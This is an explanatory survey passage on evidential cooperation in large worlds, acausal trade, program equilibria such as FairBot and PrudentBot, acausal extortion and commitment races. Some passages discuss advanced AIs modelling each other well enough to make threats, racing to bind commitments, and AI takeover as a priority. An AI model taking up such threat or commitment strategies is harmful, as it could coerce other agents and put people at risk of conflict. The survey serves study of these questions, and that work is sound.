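Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. When contributions from separate regions just add up, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own aims. Treutlein therefore uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, which allows agents' choices to be evidence about each other. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about how everyone will act, including how their choices are correlated. Any action that has some probability under this belief must be at least as good for the agent who takes it as any alternative, when each action is judged by what the agent would expect the others to do if they took it.

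In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might be almost sure that they will both cooperate, and think that otherwise they will both defect. Each then expects a better result from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The example includes a small chance of defection because a player can't work out what the other would do alongside an action that the player is certain not to take. The definition lets this chance shrink towards zero.

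Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as in a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, the parties believe that if any type departs from the plan, all the others will go back to pursuing their own aims, so no type has a reason to depart.

The Nash bargaining solution passes this test, as does almost every other outcome, including some wasteful plans. The suffering reducer and the art lover could be in equilibrium with any share between 6% and 50% spent on reducing suffering. Suppose they expect that share to be 10%, and the suffering reducer considers 15%. The theorem shows that she could consistently expect the art lover to stop cooperating altogether if she chose 15%, but it gives her no reason to expect this.

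Sensible rules can give different answers. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any amount, and each one's cooperation makes the other's 50 percentage points more likely. Alice expects to gain only if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob expects to gain only if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden finds $2.33 the most natural amount, because both then expect to gain about 17 cents. The Nash solution is $2.25, with expected gains of 12.5 cents for Alice and 25 cents for Bob, because it doesn't treat Alice's dollars as comparable to Bob's.

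Nothing terrible happens if the suffering reducer and the art lover use different rules, since both amounts are within the acceptable range. Even if each acts on the deal in the range that suits her best, so that one spends 50% on suffering and the other 6%, they both end up with about 144 units, which is well short of 180 but still better than 100.

Misunderstandings are more serious when the value of one party's action depends on what others do. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which 20 people can each send a telegram, and if exactly five do, those five win $1 billion each. Even if everyone agrees to maximise total winnings, each person still doesn't know whether to send one. Without communicating, their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with a probability of one in four, which gives only a 20% chance that anyone wins.

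Treutlein's model also assumes that all parties start with the same beliefs about which types exist and how common they are. He calls this unrealistic, at least for humans, and lists it among many open problems. Progress may be slow, since ECL isn't currently a research priority for the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to its *Overview*.

### What happens without a deal

The obvious disagreement point is for each party to pursue its own aims. In ordinary bargaining, though, a party can sometimes get better terms by threatening to do something worse for the other side than that. Nash proposed in 1953 that each party should choose its threat to improve its share of the final bargain, and the resulting disagreement point is called the threat point.

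In Treutlein's example, two players get 3 each if they pursue their own aims, and they could get 4 each by cooperating. If bargaining starts from 3 each, the Nash solution is 4 each. But the second player can also do something that leaves her with 2 and the first player with −3. If bargaining starts from there, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first player would have got if nobody had tried to cooperate.

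This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, because the first player might believe that the threat will be carried out if she refuses. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much for ECL. They work only if you can commit to carrying them out, and it seems reasonable for rational agents not to give in. Agents that can predict each other in detail might be able to make threats, but the suffering reducer knows her counterparts only through their resemblance to her, so she has no way to make one.

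Whether a deal is good also depends on when you judge it. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each get two buttons for a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can press one button, either to send some cake to themselves or to send 20% more to the other. Before they know the flavour, the best plan is to send all the cake to whoever prefers it. If an ordinary portion of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 unit, each agent gets 2.2 units on average under this plan, compared with 1.5 if they both keep their own cake.

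Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under the plan, the strawberry lover gets nothing, though she could have 1 unit by keeping her cake. A new deal, in which each sends cake to the other, would give her 1.2 units and the vanilla lover 2.4. But if they change the terms like this whenever they learn the flavour, each can expect only 1.8 units beforehand. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should be updateless about the weights and settle them before learning whom they favour. He doubts that the weights would change much in practice, because nobody is likely to learn enough about the multiverse to know which values are badly placed. Treutlein replies that parties always have some beliefs from which to judge a deal, and that rational parties won't join if they expect to lose given those beliefs.

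### Leaving somebody out

Some of the parties could make a smaller deal of their own, but a bargaining model allows only a deal that everyone accepts or no deal at all. In an example from Treutlein, three parties get 3 each by pursuing their own aims. The first two can work on an aim they share, which gives them 5 each, or on something that all three value. The third can do very little for the others. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the party who contributes least gets the most. The first two would do better to leave the third out and get 5 each.

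An outcome is stable if no group of parties could all do better by breaking away, and game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. Treutlein proves that the core always contains at least one outcome when contributions from different regions are additive. He assumes that the parties left behind make no threats, but may settle on whichever efficient deal is worst for those who left.

A stable outcome can still leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In a second example, the first two parties get 5 each by pursuing their separate aims, and the third gets 15, mostly because she happens to benefit from what they do. If the first two instead pursue an aim they share, they get 8 each and the third gets only 5. Another plan would give the first two 6 each and the third 17, which is better for all three than not cooperating, but the pair would rather have 8. No plan gives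 the pair 8 each and the third 15. So if the terms must give everyone at least what they would get without cooperation, the pair will always prefer to drop them and pursue their shared aim.

Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome without any cooperation as the disagreement point. He suggests instead using what each party could secure alone if the others made the efficient deals that were worst for it. This lowers the third party's fallback from 15 to 5. Some stable outcome then leaves everyone at or above their fallback, but the Nash solution may still be unstable. In this example it gives the pair 7 each and the third party 11, and the pair can still get 8 each by leaving. Using a stable outcome as the disagreement point would make the Nash solution stable too, but you would first have to choose which stable outcome to use.

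Finnveden found the same problem without assuming any bargaining rule. Two people can each press a button that costs them $1, costs a third person $1, and gives the other member of the pair $3. If they both press, they gain $2 each and the third person loses $2. The third person has a button that costs her $1 and gives each of them $1. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, but the pair would need $4 between them to do as well as they would without her, and she would need at least $0 to do as well as if nobody had cooperated.

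She might still press her button, hoping the pair will send her some money if she does. If they sent her $1.50 in total, she would lose $1.50 instead of $2, and they would gain $2.25 each. Finnveden isn't sure she could reasonably expect this. Each member of the pair can take their own choice as evidence about the other's, and they get $2 each whether she helps or not.

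## Can agents trade by predicting each other, and can they make threats?

Unlike evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), trade by prediction can work between agents who reason quite differently. Each agent does its part only if it predicts that the other will too. But an agent that can predict you this well might also be able to threaten you.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can model trade by prediction exactly. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each receives the other's source code, analyses it, and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect).

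*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) starts with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No program can exploit CliqueBot, because a program with the same code makes the same choice. But renaming one variable in one of two CliqueBots makes them defect against each other, and two civilisations that had never met would have essentially no chance of writing identical code. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to judge them all in advance.

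A program could also run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs try this, they run each other forever.

FairBot instead searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. (Arithmetic can describe programs because you can encode any program as a number.) If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate back.

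Vladimir Slepnev used a result in logic called Löb's theorem to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This outcome is less obvious because mutual defection seems just as consistent. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so if neither could find a proof, both would defect.

According to Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. A consistent system can't prove every statement, so it can't prove this claim for every X. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

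1. The second FairBot's code shows that if A has a proof, B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. Similarly, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore has a proof.
5. Each FairBot searches until it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and then cooperates.

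The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then X is true". If L had a proof, you could check it and so prove that L has a proof. Together, these two proofs would prove X. You already know that if X has a proof, X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true. That is what L means, so you have now proved L, and X follows.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. If two programs cooperate by default and defect only if they find a proof that the other defects, the same argument shows that both will defect.

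FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do FairBots that use different axioms, if their axiom systems have enough in common. A practical FairBot would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the argument for cooperation still works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, even though FairBot would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

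| | Exact copy | Same program, written differently | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot may look ruthless because it defects against agents that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues defend it with a joke about catching a cold. You would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, but it didn't. On paper, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus has cooperated with you, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by going to a party and spreading it.

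No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature it detects. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. In games with several good outcomes, proofs also don't determine which one the programs will reach, so they still have to bargain. Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since real agents rarely exchange code reliably and the proofs may be too long to be practical.

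### Searching for both answers at once

FairBot defects when it can't find a proof, but a program can't finish searching an endless list of proofs, so in practice it needs an arbitrary stopping point. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander proposed that a program should search for both a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect, and act on whichever it finds first.

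The first attempt, from November 2026, failed. The program cooperated with itself and with CooperateBot, but it ran forever against DefectBot. It would defect only if it first found a proof that it would cooperate, which could happen only if arithmetic were inconsistent.

Five days later, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) described a version that works. It cooperates if it first proves that there is a proof of the other program's cooperation, and defects if it first proves that a proof of the other program's defection comes before any proof of its own. This program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, though like FairBot it doesn't exploit CooperateBot. The two conditions came from a brute-force search, and transhumanist_atom_understander has no independent rationale for them. The match-checking software ran out of time when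 the program played itself, but Anthropic's AI model Claude found an intermediate result that was enough to complete the proof with Löb's theorem.

Causal decision theorists can use programs like these too, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). If the other program will read yours, your choice of program affects what it does. But reading code requires a causal link, so this reasoning doesn't apply to agents beyond the cosmic horizon, who can't receive your code.

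### Finding a partner you can't see

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that trading without contact is less strange than it sounds, because people sometimes trade without meeting first, or without checking that the other side delivered. Suppose you discover that an ancient civilisation wanted apples in particular places and would donate to charity in return. Nothing seems to have destroyed it, and its descendants may still honour the arrangement, so you put an apple in the right place and hope for a donation.

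One commenter objected that the descendants in this example can come and look for the apple, but distant agents can't. If distant agents donate because they predict that you will place an apple, you may as well keep it, unless their prediction somehow depends on what you actually do. That dependence is the controversial part of acausal trade, and the example leaves it out.

Another commenter thought there were far too many possible partners. Perhaps one civilisation in 10^100, or fewer, would care about your apple, and perhaps half of those would trade to keep apples away. No computer could devote enough time to finding out which group was larger. A third commenter compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should worship God in case he rewards believers. Other gods might reward different beliefs, and you can't assume that only one god is possible.

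I think these objections succeed against any partner you have only imagined, because you can imagine another who wants the opposite. They are weaker if you have some evidence about what distant agents usually want. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that advanced civilisations might collect this evidence by simulating worlds like ours in the period shortly before those worlds can make binding deals. The civilisations could find out who ends up in power, what those people value and whether they would trade.

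Even so, they could simulate only a sample. Suppose there are a trillion civilisations and each simulates a million others at random. About a million of them will simulate yours, but you will simulate only about one of those million. You could still trade in a circle by helping civilisations that help the ones they simulate. To check that they do, you would have to simulate their simulations, which takes more computation. If you don't check, they can accept help and give none.

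Two civilisations that do simulate each other face the same regress as programs that run each other. They could end it by letting each simulation stop at random. Suppose each simulated civilisation has a 5% chance of simply cooperating, and otherwise looks one level deeper and copies what it sees. The chain always ends in cooperation, and each level copies the one below, so both sides cooperate. But the chain has about 20 levels on average, so they may have to run about 20 nested civilisations to make one deal.

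Trade is harder still if one side is much better at predicting. Suppose a superintelligence could give you 10 units in return for 1. It can model you accurately, but you can only picture it vaguely. Your picture is the same whether or not it would reciprocate, so its reciprocating doesn't make you more likely to cooperate. It therefore has no reason to reciprocate, and you have no reason to give up your unit. The superintelligence might gain by being simple enough for you to understand, but you would still need some way to learn what it was like.

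### Predicting norms instead of individuals

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) argues that civilisations could predict each other with less computation than in stories where they simulate each other. Each can write out an argument about what the other will do, as FairBot does, without running the other's whole world. Critch also thinks that looking for a single partner is inefficient, and that a civilisation would do better to work out what civilisations in general would value or tolerate, since many of them could then reward it at once.

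Payor's lemma shows how a norm could support itself without an infinite regress if everyone adopts the policy "I will follow the norm if I can prove that we would all follow it given a proof that we all do."

If there were a proof that everyone follows the norm, there would also be a proof of the weaker claim that such a proof is enough, so under the policy everyone would follow the norm. This proves that such a proof is enough. The policy's condition is met, so everyone follows the norm.

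Critch thinks human moral philosophy already does something roughly like this when people ask which rules everyone could endorse on reflection. He expects many of the resulting norms to concern boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, which you shouldn't cross without consent. Such norms would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations to get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

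Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their values and merging them into one utility function. Critch replied that they would still have to decide how to merge, and would have to protect themselves from anyone who exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. He sees these as questions about boundaries too. Dai also suspected that most participants might be AIs that other civilisations had accidentally created with the wrong values, which would make the norms harder to predict. Another commenter expected the most aggressive expanders to control most of the resources.

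Broad norms are plausibly easier to predict than individuals, but Payor's lemma doesn't determine which norms to expect. The same proof would work for a norm of painting every moon blue if everyone had adopted that policy towards it. Boundaries may be a more natural choice because anything that survives has to maintain some. But powerful civilisations could respect each other's boundaries and still ignore those of people who have nothing to offer them, as another commenter on the post worried. Critch himself doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

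### Threats

An acausal threat works like an acausal trade, except that one side offers to refrain from harm. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about such threats.

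The post relies mainly on a reply that Yudkowsky wrote in 2014. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change the past. It might punish them anyway if it followed a decision theory other than CDT, but it would much rather they believed in the punishment and it didn't have to carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if you could distinguish a superintelligence that would really punish you from one that wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to do this, even if they were trying to make themselves vulnerable.

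A commenter asked why a future superintelligence wouldn't punish people if this made them even slightly more likely to obey. Punishing them wouldn't have this effect, because people's guesses about the superintelligence don't depend on what it actually does. Another commenter agreed that such threats probably don't work on humans, but worried that advanced AIs may be able to model each other well enough for the threats to work.

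Between agents who can predict each other, the usual defence is to ignore threats. Suppose someone can spend 1 unit to do you 10 units of harm, and demands 5 units for leaving you alone. If you give in with probability *q*, making the threat gains them

5*q* − (1 − *q*)

on average, which is positive only if *q* is more than 1/6. So if you would refuse more than five times in six, a threatener who can predict this has no reason to threaten you.

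If you judge each threat only by its consequences after it arrives, you will pay 5 to avoid losing 10, and anyone who can predict this will threaten you. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing a blackmailer even if your secret then comes out. Schwarz, a philosopher who criticises FDT, explains that its proponents Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. A causal decision theorist would still call it irrational to refuse a blackmailer who has already made a threat.

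Refusing to give in to threats works only if it affects whether people make them. Some threateners might threaten everybody regardless. Suppose you would receive *u* threats whatever your policy, and *r* more if you gave in. You would lose 10*u* by refusing and 5(*u* + *r*) by giving in, so refusing is better only if it deters more threats than you still receive (*r* > *u*).

If you made an exception and gave in to threateners who don't respond to your policy, people who want something from you would gain by building machines that threaten everyone, whatever their policies, and hiding who built them.

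The defence also fails if the threatener has other reasons to carry out the threat. A government jails thieves partly to deter other people, so a thief can't make jail pointless by ignoring the threat.

Finally, you have to be able to recognise a threat. Someone who refuses any deal that gives them less than half may be trying to extort you or just rejecting a bad offer. You can compare what they propose to do with what they would have done if they simply pursued their own aims. But this comparison doesn't settle how to divide the gains from a deal, and each side can sincerely believe that the other is demanding too much.

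### Committing before you look

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, he has to swerve. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that agents who choose purely by consequences may all rush to make commitments like this, before they have thought about what they are committing to.

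You are first if you commit before working out what the other side has committed to, even if they committed at an earlier time. If you model them before committing, you may discover that they have already bound themselves and you will then have to adapt, so you can lose by thinking about them too soon.

For example, suppose two agents can divide 10 units between them. Each can either commit immediately to demanding 8 or model the other first. If only one commits immediately, it gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If both model each other first, they get 5 each. If both commit immediately, their demands add up to more than 10 and they get nothing.

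If the other side commits early with probability *b*, committing early is worth 8(1 − *b*) to you on average, and looking first is worth 2*b* + 5(1 − *b*). Committing early is better whenever *b* is below 60%. If each side commits early exactly 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and they average 3.2 units each instead of the 5 they would get if both looked first. Both commit early 36% of the time and get nothing.

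This assumes that the two choices are independent. If the agents reason very similarly, committing early is evidence that the other has too, so both should look first. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AIs to bargain in similar enough ways.

Even agents who want to be fair can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier three-party example, the Nash solution gave two thirds of the surplus to the aim that two of the parties shared, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave it half. If those two insist on two thirds and the third party insists on half, their demands add up to 7/6 of the surplus. If both sides have bound themselves to punish anyone who asks for more than a fair share, they will fight,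 although neither meant to exploit the other.

They could limit the damage by sometimes accepting an offer they consider unfair. Suppose the third party thinks the other two deserve only half, but they demand two thirds. If it accepts with a probability slightly below three quarters, they get slightly less than half on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than half. The deal fails about a quarter of the time instead of always. Both sides must still leave themselves this option before committing to anything harsher.

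*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could avoid a commitment race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster, but no longer thought it would be easy to resist the other side's influence.

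Updateless agents can plan for many contingencies in advance, which should prevent some of the most careless commitments. But DiGiovanni argues that they still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, so their demands can conflict. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that updateless agents may coordinate worse than others, because they can be stuck with mistaken starting beliefs. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict.

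A commitment helps you only if the other side can detect it. Commitment races are therefore a more serious problem for AIs that can inspect or accurately model each other than for people today. People can't make their commitments visible to distant agents, and often can't bind themselves at all. Kokotajlo writes that he resolved to be updateless when he learned about the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

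## What should someone who accepts the argument do differently?

Accepting evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) does little to help someone answer most everyday political questions. Oesterheld admits that we know too little about distant cooperators to work out how they would want us to vote on abortion, the death penalty or mass surveillance. His recommendations, many of which he calls tentative, are mostly actions that should serve a wide range of values at once.

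### Helping other people cooperate

One recommendation is to promote ordinary cooperation on Earth, even between people whose aims mean nothing to you. Suppose two groups are in conflict and neither has any interest in ECL. Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with group 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Group 2 cooperates | Group 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
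| Group 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without ECL, you would have no reason to get involved. With it, if the two groups' values are equally common among distant cooperators, you should act as if you wanted to maximize the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each group you persuade to cooperate adds 1. But if a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, persuading only one group would lower the sum from 2 to 1.

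If group 1 accepts ECL, it should also maximise the sum, so in a single round it should cooperate whatever group 2 does. But over many rounds, group 2 would learn that it can safely defect, and the sum would stay at 3 instead of reaching 4. Oesterheld thinks group 1 might therefore punish defection to some extent, but he doesn't know the best strategy because game theorists have hardly studied this game.

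Peace between two groups can also harm a third. Oesterheld imagines that the survivors of a nuclear war rebuild a society that worries less about violence than ours. If enough distant cooperators wanted societies like that, ECL would give you a reason to sabotage cooperation between nuclear powers. He finds this implausible because it requires a series of doubtful guesses, but you could reach many other alarming conclusions in the same way.

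### Which values to encourage

Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and you live in a society with an average level of concern for it. If you campaign for people to care more about suffering and less about nature or art, you should expect people elsewhere who care less than average about suffering to campaign in the opposite direction, and your efforts and theirs will cancel out. Oesterheld therefore advises against such campaigns, unless your society's values are far from the average among cooperators. In that case, it may help if cooperators everywhere pull their own societies towards the average.

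Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL* (2023), gives a similar argument about two factions that can either fight for influence or work on something they both want, such as preventing human extinction. If faction A's supporters here choose the shared aim, A loses a little influence on this planet. But faction B's supporters on some other planet are probably making the same choice, so A gains influence there, and both factions get more of what they want. Finnveden doubts that this matters much now, because the contests that could shape the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, aren't mainly about what should happen across the universe.

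Oesterheld also favours promoting values that many cooperators are likely to share. A distant agent may value loyalty, but not loyalty to your country, so he would rather encourage people to care about welfare and fairness than about national loyalty, authority or religious purity. But people disagree about whether inequality or redistribution is unfair, and agents who care only about private aims would lose if everyone moved resources to shared ones.

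Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how large the gains from shared aims could be. In it, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same quantity of happy civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If they all switch from simulations to happy civilisations, each person gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

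Normally, each person would want to keep making simulations while everyone else switched, but strong enough correlations remove that incentive, as they do in the donation game. With ECL, the multiplier is the number of correlated agents who share your common aims divided by the number who share your private ones. The Forethought researchers disagree about its size because they disagree about how closely people's values correlate with how they make decisions. They also note that people who always spend a fixed share of their money on shared aims wouldn't spend more if that spending achieved more.

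Oesterheld is mostly a utilitarian, but he thinks ECL gives him a reason to encourage people to hold a mixture of moral views. He would also encourage moral reflection. He isn't sure how much insect suffering matters, for example, so he would benefit if people elsewhere thought harder about such questions. But many people support open debate because they expect their own side to win, and they can't all be right. Debate can also make people more extreme, so it might not bring their values closer to those of distant cooperators.

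Finally, he suggests that small groups of cooperators should focus on spreading the idea instead of helping distant agents directly. Someone who persuades two other people adds more cooperation than she could provide alone.

### How far priorities should shift

Finnveden writes for people with what he calls universe-wide values. If their choices affected enough distant worlds, these people would care mostly about the effects there. He estimates how much ECL should change several of their priorities:

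| Priority | Estimated effect of ECL |
|---|---|
| Helping people who disagree with you about whether to focus on creating good futures or preventing suffering | Their values get at least 10% as much weight as your own |
| Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI | Slightly less important, but probably still at least half as valuable as before |
| Preventing AI from taking over | Slightly less important, but probably still at least half as valuable as before |
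| Making AI that doesn't share our values treat alien civilisations better | 1.5 to 10 times as valuable |

The top row uses Finnveden's rough guess that his decisions give 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He thinks the case is unusually strong here because people on both sides have already thought about ECL in similar ways. He advises them to help each other when it is easy, and to choose their work a little more by what they are good at and a little less by what they value.

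Extinction becomes slightly less bad because aliens might settle some of the space that humans would have used. Finnveden estimates that nobody else would ever reach about a third of that space, and that there may be a one in three chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth. If you cared about everyone else's values as much as your own, extinction would therefore waste about ⅓ × ⅓, or roughly a tenth, of the space. But he would be surprised if ECL justified giving a random alien's values more than half as much weight as your own. At half weight or less, you would still lose at least half the value even if aliens took over all the space.

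Similarly, an AI that took over would at least get what it wanted, and distant AIs might want the same thing. Finnveden is less sure that ECL applies here, because an AI's mind and circumstances may be too different from ours for our choices to be evidence of its choices. If both shifts are real, they partly cancel out for someone choosing between preventing extinction and preventing an AI takeover.

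He also suggests, more speculatively, that a good future may have to satisfy many complicated and specifically human preferences, while almost everyone recognises suffering as bad. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choice is on average only half as strong a sign of what they will do. ECL would then make reducing suffering 10 × ½ = 5 times as valuable. He says he has thought about this less than anything else on his list.

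### Where the largest estimate comes from

Finnveden explains the estimate of 1.5 to 10 in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. Suppose you can benefit either your own values by *x* units or a random distant civilisation's values by 1 unit. Let vᵢ be how much civilisation *i*'s values overlap with yours, from 0 to 1, and let *f* be the average overlap. Without ECL, you value the benefit to the random civilisation at *f*.

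Now let cᵢ be the probability that civilisation *i* makes the choice that matches yours because of the correlation between you. If you favour your own values, civilisation *i* is more likely by cᵢ to favour its own, which is worth x · vᵢ to you. If you help a random civilisation, it is more likely by cᵢ to do the same, which is worth *f* to you. So you should help if

f · Σcᵢ > x · Σcᵢvᵢ.

Compared with ignoring ECL, this multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

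Σcᵢ ÷ Σcᵢvᵢ = 1 + [(1 − f) ÷ f] × (b ÷ a).

Here *a* is your average correlation with other civilisations, weighted by how much they share your values, and *b* is the same average weighted by how much they don't.

Finnveden thinks there is a one in three chance that his values are simple ones that a third of civilisations share, and a two in three chance that they are complicated and overlap with others' by only 10%. This makes *f* about 18%. He guesses that *b* is a third of *a*, so the multiplier is about 2.5. A unit of benefit to a random civilisation would then be worth about 45% as much to him as a unit for his own values, instead of 18%. He calls these numbers "terrible", which is why he gives the wider range.

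The result depends heavily on *b* ÷ *a*, the value about which he feels most clueless. With *f* still at 18%, the multiplier changes as follows:

| *b* ÷ *a* | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 |
| 1/10 | 1.5 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 |

Finnveden points to Oesterheld and to Treutlein's wagers for other discussions of this ratio. A commenter objected that Treutlein's wager supports acting as if your decisions correlate with those of agents who aren't exact copies of you, but those agents could still share your values.

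### If counterparts mostly share your values

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. If agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, which is plausible on the model of decision-making he sketches, *b* ÷ *a* is close to zero. In that case, someone could accept the whole argument for ECL and still act almost exactly as they would have otherwise.

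Whether this is right may depend on which decision you are making. Suppose you are considering a commitment to promote the combined values of everyone you cooperate with. Agents with all sorts of aims could consider the same commitment for the same reasons, so your decision might be good evidence about theirs. But you would still have to carry out the commitment, and you might later have to choose between paying for a concert hall and relieving suffering, which is what you care about. That choice may be evidence mainly about agents in very similar situations, many of whom will share your values.

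An agent that could rewrite its own values wouldn't have to choose again later. People can only change their values slightly, for example by spending time with others who have different aims. Permanently changing your values because of an argument you might later reject would also be risky.

Jim Buhler accepted ECL in theory but argued in a 2023 essay, posted on LessWrong in 2025, that it shouldn't change which causes people work on. He imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on an enormous scale. Before she changes her plans, she must have counterparts with different values, know what they want and how common each set of values is among them, and work out what she can do for them. Buhler thinks she should assume she can't meet these conditions until someone gives her good evidence that she can.

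His main reason is that correlations between decisions are fragile. For Alice's choice to be evidence about someone else's, both must use compatible decision theories, have similar information, and form beliefs from it in similar ways. But Alice's reaction to an argument might depend on her mood or on who explains it to her, so even she might decide differently on two different days.

Buhler compares Alice's counterparts to animals that look and behave alike, which usually have a common ancestor. He thinks agents who meet all these conditions will usually have similar origins too, and therefore similar values. A few might have come to think the same way despite different origins. But Alice would have no reason to expect those agents' values to be typical of cooperators in general, so studying what cooperators usually want wouldn't tell her how to help them.

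Fragility alone doesn't establish Buhler's conclusion. For simplicity, he treats two agents' decisions as either linked or not, but if moods make Alice less predictable, they may weaken the evidence without removing it. Moods also weaken her correlation with agents who share her values, and if both correlations shrink by the same factor, *b* ÷ *a* stays the same. The comparison with animals is more relevant because it gives a reason to expect *b* to be much smaller than *a*. Buhler later wrote that he disagreed with some of his essay and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

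If *b* ÷ *a* is small but not zero, ECL can still affect very lopsided choices. According to Finnveden's formula, you should help a random civilisation by 1 unit if this takes less than

f + (1 − f) × (b ÷ a)

units away from your own values. Suppose almost no civilisation shares your values, so *f* is close to zero, and *b* is a hundredth of *a*. You should then help only if you can give others more than 100 units for each unit you give up. Oesterheld's suffering reducer, who could provide exactly 100 units by giving up 1, would be at the break-even point.

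### Not knowing which acts help

Alice might also identify the right counterparts but misjudge what they want her to do. Buhler thinks she is much more likely to waste her efforts than to gain from cooperation. She could try to simulate her counterparts to find out what they want, but he expects good simulations to use more resources than she could gain and bad ones to mislead her. He quotes Carlsmith, who suspects that any such efforts based on our present understanding would look very misguided in hindsight, even if the underlying decision theory turned out to be right.

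This kind of doubt can also affect decisions that seemed easy before. Suppose an act does 5 units of good nearby, and its acausal effects could be anything from 1,000 units of good to 1,000 units of harm. If you think good and harm are equally likely, the acausal effects cancel out on average and you can decide based on the 5 units. But if you have no basis for assigning probabilities, you can't assume that they cancel. Taking ECL seriously might therefore leave you less sure what to do than you were before you heard of it.

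*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* replies that you don't need to identify the other agents or know exactly what they value. You can choose actions that should serve many different values, and hope that some of your counterparts do the same. Its main example is building advanced AI systems, if we build them at all, to cooperate with agents that have different values. Finnveden similarly thinks it reasonable to guess that aliens would prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. Oesterheld suggests trying to prevent outcomes that almost everyone would hate, such as war, suffering and early death.

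These guesses seem sensible, and they make your help less likely to be useless. But they don't answer DiGiovanni's objection. If your choice gives you evidence almost entirely about agents who share your values, knowing how to help everyone else gives you little extra reason to do it.

### Leaving the decision to successors

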